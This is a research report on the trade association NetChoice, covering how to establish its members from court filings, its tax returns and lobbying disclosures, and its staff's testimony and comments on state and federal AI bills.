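# NetChoice: its members, money, lobbying disclosures and spokespeople on AI policy

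## What NetChoice is and how to establish who its members are

NetChoice is a Washington trade association of internet companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon. Online businesses founded it in 2001, and its *About Us* page describes them as a coalition "facing barriers to e-commerce". Its early work opposed such barriers. NetChoice joined a Supreme Court brief against Michigan's ban on wine shipments from other states, and later sued six states over laws that made out-of-state websites collect sales tax. Steve DelBianco is its president and chief executive. In August 2026 the staff also included Amy Bos, vice president of government affairs, and Patrick Hedger, director of policy. The board includes Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

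The association lobbies, sends witnesses to legislative hearings, comments on draft rules and sues. On 13 November 2026 Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced a challenge to a state law that will make websites show official warning messages. By then NetChoice's website listed 27 of its own cases, spread over 18 states. Two more followed on 24 November, against Vermont and again New York, according to EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a privacy group and a critic of NetChoice.)

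Most of these cases concern social media, children and content moderation. The website's menu now lists artificial intelligence as one of ten issues, and NetChoice's work on it includes testimony and written comments. In March 2026, for example, NetChoice (2026) opposed a Connecticut AI bill, SB 5, arguing that the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws already address the risks.

### What membership implies

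NetChoice is a trade association. Companies pay dues to such a body to pursue their common interests, and its staff lobby, testify and sue in its name. NetChoice is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues, so it is exempt from income tax, but payments to it are not charitable gifts. A search of court records needs to cover two forms of its name, because its general counsel, Bartlett Cleland (2024), called it "NetChoice, LLC d/b/a NetChoice" in a declaration of 1 November 2024, while its 2026 complaints use only "NetChoice".

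The best evidence of how much say members have is a second declaration, which Cleland signed for a California case later that month. In *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland in Support of Plaintiff NetChoice's Motion*, Cleland (2024) described developing the policy agenda by "working closely with the CEO, Board of Directors, and members" to pick legislative and regulatory priorities. Members therefore have some influence over what NetChoice works on. It is unclear from this sentence whether they vote, whether the largest members have more influence, or whether any one member can block a position.

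It is therefore fair to say that a member helps pay for NetChoice's work and can influence its agenda. But concluding that a member such as Pinterest opposes a particular AI bill requires evidence from Pinterest, not just NetChoice's testimony against the bill.

Such evidence exists for some members on some laws. TikTok, Google and Meta each sued California's attorney general in November 2025. When NetChoice (2026) asked a court in March 2026 to suspend a South Carolina law, it relied partly on a declaration by Denise Paolucci, a co-owner of the small blogging site Dreamwidth. A lawsuit by a company or a sworn statement by its owner shows that the company has taken a position, which membership alone does not, since a member may never have looked at the case.

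Under the law of standing, which decides who may bring a lawsuit, an association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, if the case is relevant to the association's purpose, and if the court can decide it without the members taking part individually. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Nebraska sets out this test and invokes it "on behalf of its members". The last condition means a company can be a member and be named in a complaint without doing anything further.

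The first condition helps show who NetChoice's members are, because NetChoice has to identify members whom the law affects. The state's lawyers have good reason to check that claim.

### Where to find the members on a given date

NetChoice lists only its current members on its website, and it can change the list without notice. To establish who was a member in 2024, for example, a researcher needs a copy of the page from that year.

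In court filings, NetChoice's lawyers tend to cite its member page through Perma.cc, a service that stores a fixed, dated copy of a web page. They cited one such copy in the November 2024 declaration, another in February 2026 and a third in June 2026. Lawyers can cite an old copy in a new filing, so the date to rely on is the copy's. In the Nebraska complaint they used an ordinary shortened link instead, and the page it leads to may have changed since.

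The other source is the court filings, which are either declarations or complaints. A declaration is a witness's sworn statement. In his, Cleland wrote that he had personal knowledge of the facts and "could and would competently testify" to them. A complaint, the document lawyers file to open a case, does not have to be sworn and usually names only the members whom the challenged law would affect.

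Cleland's declaration of 12 November 2024 has the longer list. He wrote that the members "include a broad array of popular online services" and named 37, including Airbnb, Alibaba.com, Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix, PayPal, Pinterest, Snap, Waymo, X and Yahoo!.

Counted by owner, the 37 names on the list represent 26 companies and one trade association, Travel Tech. Expedia, HomeAway, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Travelocity, Trivago and VRBO all belong to, or are controlled by, Expedia Group. Alphabet owns Google, Waymo (driverless cars) and Wing (delivery drones). AOL, Oath and Yahoo! were one business at the time.

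The most telling entry is Oath, the name Verizon gave its combined AOL and Yahoo business in 2017 and dropped in early 2019. Cleland was still listing it nearly six years later, alongside AOL and Yahoo. Earlier in 2024, Carl Szabo (2024), Cleland's predecessor as general counsel, signed a declaration in a Texas case with the same names in the same order, in almost the same sentences. The paragraph was probably copied from case to case without anyone compiling a new list.

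This makes the list somewhat less reliable, because if a defunct brand can stay on it for years, a company that has left might too. The word "include" also means there may be members Cleland did not mention. I would still trust the list for the large names, most of which reappear in later filings, but I would want a second source for the small ones.

Later in the same declaration, Cleland listed the members whose services the California law appeared to cover: Google, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest and X. He left out Snap, which he had named as a member a few pages earlier. A list of affected members is therefore not a full membership list, and nearly everything available from 2026 is a list of this kind.

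### Who has joined since 2024

The fullest of these lists is from February 2026, when NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against South Carolina named Amazon, Automattic, Discord, Dreamwidth, Duolingo, Google, Meta, Netflix, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, TikTok, X and YouTube. NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Minnesota, from June, had a shorter list because the Minnesota law applies only to social media. The newest list is in a trade press article from 27 November, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026). It says NetChoice represents companies "including" those named in the South Carolina complaint, but doesn't mention Dreamwidth, Duolingo or Nextdoor.

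Five of the names are not among Cleland's 37: Automattic (which owns the blogging site Tumblr), Discord, Duolingo, Reddit and TikTok. The word "include" means Cleland's list may be incomplete, so they could already have been members in November 2024. That is unlikely for most of them, because a list that named Swimply, which rents out private swimming pools, would hardly have omitted a company as well known as Reddit.

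Departures are much harder to establish. Of the members Cleland named, 28 are missing from these 2026 lists, including Airbnb, eBay, Lyft, PayPal and Waymo, but that is not evidence that they left. NetChoice had no reason to name Waymo, a driverless car company, in a suit against a law on social media warnings. The places to check are the archived member pages that NetChoice cited in the South Carolina and Minnesota cases, and a newer declaration by Cleland on the South Carolina docket.

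OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Apple are not among Cleland's 37 names, nor among the members whom NetChoice or Sugue named in 2026. Their absence is reasonable evidence that none of them belonged in late 2024, since a lawyer listing well-known members would have wanted to include Microsoft and Apple. It is weak evidence for 2026, because most of the lists concern social media and would leave out an AI laboratory even if it were a member. None of this evidence covers the association's first two decades, so it cannot show that any of the four has never been a member.

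The filings identify NetChoice's members only in the paragraphs on the parties and on standing, so finding a company's name elsewhere in them does not show that it is a member. Cleland's declaration and the Nebraska complaint, for example, mention Apple and Microsoft as makers of parental controls, and the South Carolina complaint mentions Hulu as a streaming service that recommends programmes.

### TikTok's removal and return

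The date can matter when establishing who belongs to NetChoice. TikTok, for example, joined in 2019 and was no longer a member by May 2024, weeks after Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it banned in the United States.

Politico broke the story on 8 or 9 May (later accounts differ on the day). Two people familiar with the matter said that NetChoice "came under pressure from Scalise's office to dump TikTok" (quoted in Hermes 2024, a review for the Media Law Resource Center). Steve Scalise was the Republican House majority leader. A third person gave Politico a milder version, which Muffett reproduced in *US Government forces NetChoice tech lobby group to eject TikTok*. In that version, nobody made a threat, and NetChoice decided to cut its ties with TikTok after learning that the House Select Committee on China would be investigating groups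 associated with the company.

The two versions are compatible, because news of a coming investigation creates pressure whatever the person passing it on intends. All three sources were anonymous, but a representative of Scalise gave Politico a statement that appeared to confirm the effort, according to the Antiwar.com article *Congress Targets TikTok's Allies Ahead of Legal Battle*. TikTok did not dispute the story either. Its spokesperson attacked "brazen efforts" by Congress to "intimidate private organizations", as quoted in Tubefilter's *Facing Congressional pressure, an influential advocacy group ends its relationship with TikTok* (2024). TikTok lost the support of a group that had backed it in several earlier court fights, when it was about to begin its largest.

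TikTok's removal is easier to verify than the motive for it. Szabo and Cleland both listed members alphabetically in 2024, and both lists go directly from Swimply to Travel Tech, without TikTok.

NetChoice's filings establish that TikTok was not a member in the summer of 2024 but was one again by February 2026. In January 2026, TikTok and ByteDance closed a deal that moved parts of the US business into a new American entity, with Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as managing investors, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026). The next month, NetChoice's South Carolina complaint named TikTok Inc. and the new venture, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, as members. The timing suggests that the sale removed the political obstacle, but the complaint gives no joining date, and TikTok could have returned at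 any point after November 2024.

### What the members have at stake in AI

NetChoice speaks on AI for companies with very different interests in it. The table groups the 37 companies Cleland named, and the five newer ones, by what each does. The groupings are judgements based on the companies' products, and some are arguable.

| Stake in AI | In Cleland's list, November 2024 | New in the 2026 lists |
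|---|---|---|
| Develops general-purpose models, itself or through a sister company | Alibaba.com, Amazon, Google, Meta, X | |
| Builds specialised AI | Pindrop, VSBLTY, Waymo, Wing | |
| Deploys AI within another service | Airbnb, eBay, Etsy, Expedia and its six sister brands, Lyft, Netflix, Nextdoor, PayPal, Pinterest, Snap, Yahoo! with AOL and Oath | Automattic, Discord, Duolingo, Reddit, TikTok |
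| Little direct stake | Dreamwidth, Fluid Truck, Lime, OfferUp, PrizePicks, StubHub, Swimply, Travel Tech, Turo | |

X is in the top row because xAI, which develops the Grok models, had the same owner as X in 2024 and bought it in 2025. TikTok could go there too because of ByteDance's models, but the app itself mainly uses AI to choose and rank videos.

Model developers are therefore a small minority of NetChoice's members, though they include the richest. The distinction between companies that develop models and those that deploy them matters when a legislature decides whom to regulate. A duty to test powerful models before release would apply to Google and Meta but not to Etsy. A rule about automated decisions on customers could apply to Airbnb, Lyft and PayPal, regardless of who built the software. NetChoice (2026) made the same distinction in comments of 31 July 2026 on a proposed policy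 statement about AI accuracy, telling the Federal Trade Commission that the agency "must distinguish between model developers and deployers".

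## Reading NetChoice's tax returns and lobbying reports

The best public record of NetChoice's finances is its Form 990, the annual return that US tax-exempt organisations file. It lists total revenue, spending by category, senior pay and the five highest-paid contractors. It does not show what individual members pay or how much NetChoice spends on AI work.

The figures for 2017 to 2023 in the table below come from *Netchoice*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's free database of nonprofit tax returns. The 2024 figures come from Siviq, a website that reproduces electronic returns line by line.

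| Tax year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.7m | $1.7m |
| 2018 | $1.5m | $1.6m |
| 2019 | $2.2m | $1.8m |
| 2020 | $3.2m | $2.5m |
| 2021 | $14.6m | $12.7m |
| 2022 | $34.1m | $31.6m |
| 2023 | $15.3m | $13.2m |
| 2024 | $22.6m | $21.5m |

The years given here are tax years, the years in which the money moved. NetChoice files late in the following year. For example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received the 2023 return on 5 September 2024, according to Cause IQ, another database. Impala's *NetChoice* attaches the $22.6m to "the 2024 filing year", which could be misread as the year the return was filed, but the figure belongs to tax year 2024. The opening balance on that return is $16,018,510, exactly what NetChoice had at the end of 2023, and the itemised expenses add up to the stated total of $21,488,246.

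If NetChoice kept to its usual timetable, it filed its 2025 return in autumn 2026. Databases can take months to add a new return, but federal law requires a tax-exempt organisation to give a copy to anyone who asks.

NetChoice's revenue more than quadrupled in 2021, rising by $11m. Its *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes suing Florida and Texas over their content moderation laws, starting a regular programme of events and making 56 videos. These activities explain some of the spending, but not who supplied the extra money.

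The yearly totals also vary more than the underlying support does. At the end of 2021 NetChoice had $8.1m in deferred revenue, meaning money received or billed for a later period and not yet counted as income. So some of the $34.1m for 2022 was probably committed a year earlier.

### What the spending bought

The next table breaks down the three most recent returns, using Siviq's data. "Other fees" are payments to outside contractors that NetChoice did not class as lobbying, legal or accounting work.

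| Category | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying fees | $16.4m | $4.5m | $6.4m |
| Legal fees | $0.7m | $1.3m | $5.9m |
| Other fees | $4.4m | $1.2m | $1.9m |
| Advertising | $2.9m | $0.6m | $0.2m |
| Staff pay and benefits | $2.5m | $2.8m | $2.7m |
| Everything else, including grants | $4.8m | $2.8m | $4.4m |

NetChoice had only 12 employees in each of these years, so it contracts out most of its work. In 2022 its largest contractors were Plus Communications ($7.2m), Remington Research ($5.7m), Nahigian Strategies ($2.5m), Bedrock Advocacy ($1.7m) and S-3 Group ($0.8m).

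NetChoice described the work of all five only as "contracted services". Together they received $17.9m, more than the whole lobbying line, so at least $1.5m of their pay must be reported under other headings. Some of it probably went on public relations. Siviq's *Nahigian Strategies* reports that NetChoice paid Nahigian $120,000 in 2020 for work it described that way.

The most likely reason for the 2022 peak is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill before Congress that year to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. NetChoice named the bill in its lobbying reports. It was also buying broadcast advertising at the time. The Federal Communications Commission's *Political Files* (2022), which stations maintain, include two NetChoice invoices from 30 June 2022. The return does not link the contractors to that bill or any other.

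The 2022 legal fees also look doubtful. NetChoice reported $666,498, exactly the amount by which its total assets fell that year. A bookkeeping error seems more likely than a coincidence, and nobody had audited the accounts. I would not use the figure to argue that NetChoice spent little on litigation in 2022.

The line for "grants and similar amounts paid" can also mislead. It is zero on the 2022 return, but NetChoice listed $3.57m of grants to other groups on Schedule I and reported the same sum among its expenses as "sponsorships".

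### Who pays

Almost all of NetChoice's revenue appears on its returns as contributions. In 2022 the only other income was $84 from investments.

Form 990 separates membership dues from other contributions. NetChoice reported $2.8m in dues and $19.4m in other contributions for 2024. For 2023 it reported $1.0m and $14.3m, according to Siviq's copy of that return. These figures don't by themselves show that most of the money came from outside NetChoice's membership.

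But the return gives a second figure for dues on Schedule C, which deals with lobbying. There NetChoice reported its entire $22.2m of contributions for 2024 as dues, assessments and similar amounts from members. The most natural explanation for the two figures is that members pay fairly small regular dues and much larger sums on top, perhaps for particular campaigns or lawsuits, though the returns do not prove this.

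The returns also don't identify who pays NetChoice. Form 990 lists large contributors on Schedule B, but the public cannot see the names on a trade association's copy, and since 2020 the Treasury has not required business leagues to give those names even to the IRS. NetChoice marked Schedule B as not required on its 2022 and 2024 returns, so even the size of the largest payments is unknown.

Researchers can identify some of NetChoice's funders from other organisations' tax returns, because a nonprofit that makes a grant has to name the recipient on its own return. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that joined NetChoice in suing Texas, gave NetChoice $518,750 in 2022. According to Cause IQ, the stated purpose was "To Support Cooperative Efforts on Platform Litigation". Impala lists the same grant at about $519,000, but that is not independent confirmation,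 since such databases copy the same returns. Researchers can check the grant on Schedule I of CCIA's 2022 return.

This grant was 1.5% of NetChoice's revenue that year. Google, Meta and Amazon are ordinary companies that do not file Form 990, so this method cannot show what they paid. The grant also shows that Schedule C is inexact, because NetChoice listed all its 2022 contributions there as money from members, but CCIA is not on Cleland's list of members.

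### Senior pay

According to ProPublica, NetChoice's 2023 pay, before benefits, was $425,958 for its president, Steve DelBianco, $361,933 for Carl Szabo and $192,500 for Amy Bos. Board member Chris Cox received $241,656. NetChoice also reported paying $247,818 to a contractor, Chris Cox Consulting, which is presumably his firm. The two sums are close, so they may be largely the same money.

NetChoice reported the same pay, to the dollar, for DelBianco, Szabo, Bos and three of their colleagues in 2023 as in 2022. It may have frozen their pay, but it is at least as likely that whoever prepared the 2023 return copied the old numbers.

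The 2024 return lists pay of $476,517 for DelBianco, $241,667 for Szabo and $210,000 for Bos. Szabo's pay fell by a third, possibly because he was general counsel for only part of the year. Cleland held that job by November. Patrick Hedger is not in the pay tables for either year, but this means little because the form covers only directors, officers, key employees and the highest-paid staff.

Anyone checking these numbers on Siviq should use the raw data at the foot of the page, because the summary table for 2023 lists $241,656 for Jonathan Zuck, an unpaid director. The raw data list that sum for Cox.

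### Federal lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires a lobbying firm to file a quarterly report for each client, stating its income from that client. An organisation whose own employees lobby files one report for itself, stating its lobbying expenses. The filer enters a "good faith estimate", rounded to the nearest $10,000, on the official form, *Lobbying Report* (2025).

Adding lobbying firms' reported income to an organisation's reported expenses usually counts some money twice, because the expenses include the fees it pays to outside firms. Suppose NetChoice paid a firm $60,000 and spent $40,000 on lobbying by its own staff. The firm would report $60,000 and NetChoice would report $100,000, which is the correct total.

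S-3 Group, a Washington lobbying firm, has represented NetChoice since November 2021. Its report for April to June 2026, in the U.S. Senate (2026) lobbying database, lists $60,000 in income from NetChoice and four lobbyists: Matt Bravo, Kate Dickens, Olivia Kurtz and Kristi Remington. All four had worked in Congress. Bravo was once director of floor operations for Steve Scalise, whose office reportedly pressed NetChoice to drop TikTok.

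The report covers three issue areas. S-3 named only the American Innovation and Choice Online Act under antitrust, and it named three bills on children's privacy and app stores under consumer issues. It listed antitrust, Section 230, the same three bills "and artificial intelligence" under telecommunications.

That is the only mention of AI. S-3 cited no AI bill and did not state a position, so the report is not evidence that the firm lobbied for preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. S-3 also did not divide the $60,000 between issues, so it would be wrong to describe the sum as spending on AI lobbying.

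Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gave the same figure for the quarter. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists $60,000 for NetChoice, nearly $6m for Meta and $5.3m for Alphabet, Google's parent. The $60,000 almost certainly comes from S-3's filing. An in-house report would have had to include both S-3's fee and the cost of NetChoice's own staff, and the last in-house report in LegiList's database is for the second quarter of 2023.

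That database may be incomplete, but NetChoice could also have lawfully stopped filing. An organisation must register only if at least one employee makes more than one lobbying contact and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of their working time for it on lobbying. NetChoice's staff do much of their work in the states and the courts.

The available totals leave long gaps:

| Period | Federal lobbying | Source of the figure |
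|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $180,000 | In-house reports, from LegiList |
| 2022 | $500,000 | In-house reports, from LegiList |
| First half of 2023 | $170,000 | In-house reports, from LegiList |
| First quarter of 2025 | $110,000 | Issue One |
| First half of 2026 | $120,000 | Issue One, $60,000 for each quarter |

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures for 2025 and 2026. The table does not show a reliable trend because the early rows list NetChoice's expenses, while at least the latest quarter lists an outside firm's income.

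Two searches of the Senate database are needed to fill the gaps, one with NetChoice as the registrant (the filer) and one with it as the client. The client search should also bring up any report for the third quarter of 2026, which was due on 20 October. Until someone checks for that report, the 2026 total covers only January to June.

NetChoice's older reports also contain little about AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NetChoice* lists many bills from those reports, on subjects such as online sales tax, privacy, Section 230 and antitrust, but no AI bills. Some entries are plainly wrong, such as H.R. 3843, a 2023 dental health bill. Congress reuses bill numbers every two years, and in the previous Congress H.R. 3843 was a bill on merger fees, which is also on the list.

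### State registers

States keep their own lobbying registers, which differ in what they require. In Virginia, Bos and DelBianco both registered on 28 May 2025 and listed AI among their subjects, according to *NetChoice*, a page by the Virginia Public Access Project. Older copies of the page listed both under consumer privacy, choice and convenience on the internet in May 2023, and by September 2024 listed AI for Bos but not for DelBianco. The entries don't give amounts or positions, and registering on a subject doesn't prove that anyone lobbied on it.

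In Minnesota, which publishes lobbying amounts, NetChoice reported $68,750 for 2024 and $80,000 for 2025 and has three lobbyists, according to State Disclosure Platform's *NetChoice*. The page does not break down the money by subject.

The interests NetChoice registered in Wisconsin include antitrust, content moderation, privacy and data centres, but not AI. State of Wisconsin's *NetChoice* also records the group's support in spring 2025 for four bills on tax financing for local development. Two concerned districts with data centres, and two concerned the city of Port Washington. AI companies need data centres, so searching the register only for "AI" would miss lobbying that matters to them.

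Wisconsin's figures for time spent also need careful reading. State of Wisconsin's *Steve DelBianco* lists zero hours for him in every half-year from January 2025 to December 2026. The last period is not over, so at least that zero is probably a default rather than a report that he spent no time lobbying.

### Why the lobbying totals are so small

In 2022 NetChoice reported $500,000 of federal lobbying under the LDA. It reported $16.6m of lobbying and political costs, 33 times as much, on its tax return for the same year. Both figures can be right, because the LDA and the tax code define lobbying differently.

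The LDA covers contacts with federal officials and the work that supports those contacts. The tax definition also includes state lobbying and appeals to the public to press legislators about a bill. An organisation may use the tax definition in its LDA reports if it ticks the box for it, but NetChoice evidently did not, because its federal total would then have been in the millions.

Firms' reports are narrow in the same way. Legis1 (2026), a company that compiles lobbying data, points out that the fees they disclose leave out legal, consulting and public-affairs work for the same client. Siviq's *S-3 Group* puts NetChoice's payments to S-3 in 2022 at $820,000, but NetChoice reported spending $500,000 on all its federal lobbying that year. The difference may have paid for work of this kind, or NetChoice may have left some fees out of its own reports. S-3's filings for 2022 would help to settle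 the question.

Some of NetChoice's most visible work on AI is also exempt. Under the LDA, testimony to a congressional committee and written comments that an agency has publicly invited do not count as lobbying contacts. NetChoice's July 2026 comments to the Federal Trade Commission on AI accuracy therefore need not appear in any lobbying report.

NetChoice reported $7,500,186 of lobbying and political costs on its tax return for 2024, about a third of all its spending. It entered the same figure on the line for election campaigning, and also repeated its lobbying totals there in 2022 and 2023. The preparer probably copied one number into both places, so the figure is not a reliable measure of election spending. The entry for lobbying activities in the raw data is "false", but that question applies only to charities.

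Litigation is the largest omission from the lobbying reports. *Lobbying Tracker* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, states that its federal totals exclude lawsuits, state lobbying and money for think tanks. NetChoice spent $5.9m on legal fees in 2024, more than four times as much as the year before. Most of it went to three law firms: Lehotsky Keller ($2.9m), Clement & Murphy ($1.5m) and Davis Wright Tremaine ($1.1m). No lobbying law requires NetChoice to report this money, and the tax return does not show how much went to each case.

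## What Carl Szabo, Patrick Hedger and Amy Bos have said about AI policy

NetChoice's testimony, letters and comments explain its positions on AI in far more detail than its lobbying reports do. Carl Szabo signed much of this work until 2024, and Patrick Hedger and Amy Bos have signed much of it since then. They argue that existing law already covers most harms from AI, that differing state laws cost companies too much, and that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce.

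Other NetChoice staff also write on AI, so it helps to check who signed a document before quoting it. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (2025), Zach Lilly asked California's governor to veto AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. Lilly was also the spokesman when NetChoice backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, a proposal the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. NetChoice's June 2025 request for a veto of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, is best attributed to the association alone unless the signature is available. The PDFs of two of Bos's Illinois submissions have "Tyler Fields" in their file names, but Bos signed both.

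### Carl Szabo, until September 2024

Szabo was NetChoice's vice president and general counsel until 20 September 2024. When he left, NetChoice mentioned only "a new opportunity", and his NetChoice profile, *Carl Szabo*, lists no later employer. Some older pages still show his former title, including the House Oversight Committee's summary of a hearing on deepfakes where he testified on 12 March 2024.

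At that hearing, Szabo argued in *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024) that AI was "already heavily regulated". Health privacy law applies to AI in healthcare, credit law applies to AI in finance, and civil rights law applies to AI in employment, credit and housing. He therefore argued that Congress should fill "discrete gaps" rather than add a separate layer of AI law.

Szabo's main example was a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. The voice company Pindrop, a NetChoice member, traced the audio to software from ElevenLabs, which suspended the user's account. Szabo took this as proof that existing law and cooperation between companies and the police were enough. But he misdated the call, which came in January 2024, not 2023, and wrongly said it announced Biden's withdrawal. It told Democrats to save their votes for November, so the state law he cited against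 false reports of a withdrawal would not have applied. The outcome only partly supports his argument, because the Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant behind the call $6m under existing rules, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression.

Szabo did want some new laws, and he attached two model bills, one on AI-altered sexual images of children and one on fake sexual images of people who had not consented. He told the subcommittee that both bills exempt satire and protect anyone who clearly labels an image as fake, but only the bill on non-consensual images contains those clauses. Under that bill, someone could legally publish a fake sexual image of a real person by labelling it as fake, which would do little for the person shown.

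A month later, Representative Nick Langworthy asked Szabo in writing whether he knew of any generative AI models with guardrails that stop them from producing child sexual abuse material. Szabo (2024) answered "All of them" in *Questions from Rep. Nick Langworthy*. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony, which described abusers using AI tools to make realistic sexual images of real children.

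### Patrick Hedger and the White House comment

Hedger, the director of policy, previously worked for free-market groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, according to NetChoice's *Patrick Hedger*. In 2025 he testified against New Hampshire SB 263, which NetChoice described as an AI bill "criminalizing speech".

Hedger's fullest statement on federal policy is *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (Hedger, 2025), a comment of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked which federal rules needlessly hold back AI. The comment makes the following requests.

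| Subject | Request | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 | Rescind and revise | Terms such as "societal risks" are vague and invite states to regulate |
| AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Revise | State laws refer to it |
| Guidance that followed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | Review, and formally rescind where appropriate | Its status is unclear, and some of it repeats existing law |
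| AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls on chips and model weights | Formally rescind and replace | American firms need certainty to expand abroad |
| Antitrust cases against large technology companies | Settle | The cases divert money and attention from AI |
| Merger filing rules and guidelines | Roll back | Investors in startups need the prospect of a sale |
| Data privacy | Pass a national law that overrides state privacy laws | AI depends on data, and state rules differ |

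The request about NIST matters most for state AI laws. Colorado's 2024 AI act gave companies that followed the NIST framework a defence against enforcement, so a federal agency could change what a state law requires in practice by rewriting the framework, without a vote in Congress or the state. Hedger presented this as a way to reduce differences between states until Congress adopts a national framework. He praised the idea of a national AI framework, but the only preemption clause he proposed was for privacy.

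Some of Hedger's evidence is weak. To show that state laws refer to the NIST framework, he quoted a 2024 article that included a California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed more than a year before Hedger wrote. He blamed the antitrust cases on Biden, but the one he discussed most, against Google's search business, began in October 2020 under President Trump. His claim that 45% of European startups' technology costs relate to compliance comes from a report by Amazon Web Services and a consultancy. Amazon is a NetChoice member and has an obvious interest in the subject.

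### The Connecticut and FTC submissions

Hedger also signed the two documents that best show NetChoice's current position. Both present the association's views, with a note that its members may not all agree.

The first is testimony of 3 March 2026 against Connecticut SB 5, a bill covering advanced AI models, AI in hiring, and "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a relationship. NetChoice (2026) supported the bill's training programmes but opposed most of the rest. It objected particularly to a section that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion foreseeably "capable of" putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy or the user's safety".

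NetChoice argued that almost any good chatbot is capable of this, so no company could know whether it was complying. That is a fair criticism of a rule based on what a product could do rather than what it does. NetChoice also argued that the state would have to decide what is true in conversations about religion or politics. But it quoted the words about factual accuracy and left out "or the user's safety". A state can stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm without settling religious questions.

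The legislature amended the bill, and on 6 May NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, arguing that the changes had not cured its defects. Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). (Some accounts may give 2 June, the date of Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).)

In March, NetChoice had objected, among other things, that private citizens could sue for punitive damages. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* explains that the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private citizens no right to sue. NetChoice's veto letter did not mention this improvement. Sidley does agree with NetChoice that the rules on AI companions may lead companies to check users' ages.

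The other document is NetChoice's comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dated 31 July 2026. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. NetChoice (2026) supported the aim but said the FTC's draft policy statement could not achieve it. The statement is guidance without the force of law, so a company that relied on it would have no defence in a state court. NetChoice asked the FTC to send Congress a report recommending a national standard with an express preemption clause. In 2024 Szabo had also insisted on Congress's role when he called Biden's executive order on AI unconstitutional.

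In the comment, NetChoice explains the difference between developers and deployers with the example of a startup that builds a customer service assistant on another company's model. The startup chooses the model, writes its instructions and designs the interface, and the laboratory that trained the model may never learn that the assistant exists. NetChoice therefore wants the startup to be responsible for telling consumers what they need to know. The laboratory would only have to give technical documentation to the businesses that license its model.

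This makes sense for choices that only the startup can see, but less so for a fault in the model itself, which the startup may be unable to detect. NetChoice also asked that no firm be liable for another firm's decisions "outside its knowledge and beyond its control". If the FTC accepted both requests, a hidden fault could mislead a consumer without either company having broken the rules on deception.

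NetChoice also wanted protection for companies that limit their models' output for safety reasons or to comply with a state law. The comment describes xAI, the developer of Grok, as a NetChoice member.

### Amy Bos on state bills

Bos is vice president of government affairs and was previously director of state and federal affairs. Before that, she worked for the Internet Association, another trade group, and spent 16 years on Capitol Hill, according to NetChoice's *Amy Bos*. In 2026 she signed submissions against at least four state AI bills.

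| Bill | Date of submission | Main provision opposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan SB 760, on companion chatbots and minors | 4 March | Liability even if the company did not know the user was a minor | Unconfirmed |
| Missouri SB 1012, on AI liability and companion chatbots | 12 May | Treating AI systems as products in liability law | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 316, on AI companions | 27 May | Keeping product liability claims available | Unconfirmed |
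| Illinois SB 315, on the safety of the most advanced models | 2 June | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed 6 July, with the audits |

Readers can check the three unconfirmed outcomes on the state legislatures' websites. The Missouri bill was still in a House committee three days before the regular session had to end, so it probably failed.

Bos (2026) makes the most specific case in her letter *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*. She points out that the bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for the safety of advanced models. There is also no system for licensing auditors, and a company that fails to comply could face penalties of up to $3m. The bill does not say who should write the standards, though supporters could answer that a 2028 deadline gives the profession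 a reason to develop them.

Her claim that startups would suffer most is much weaker. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that the law applies only to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue. It also reported that Governor JB Pritzker answered the law's critics by saying the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability".

In 2024, Szabo told Congress that product liability was among the laws that "already provide robust accountability mechanisms" for AI. Bos took a different position in *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act Opposition Testimony* (2026), calling a section that preserves product liability claims "unworkable". She argued that courts developed product liability for physical goods that fail in predictable ways, while AI systems can behave in ways their makers never programmed.

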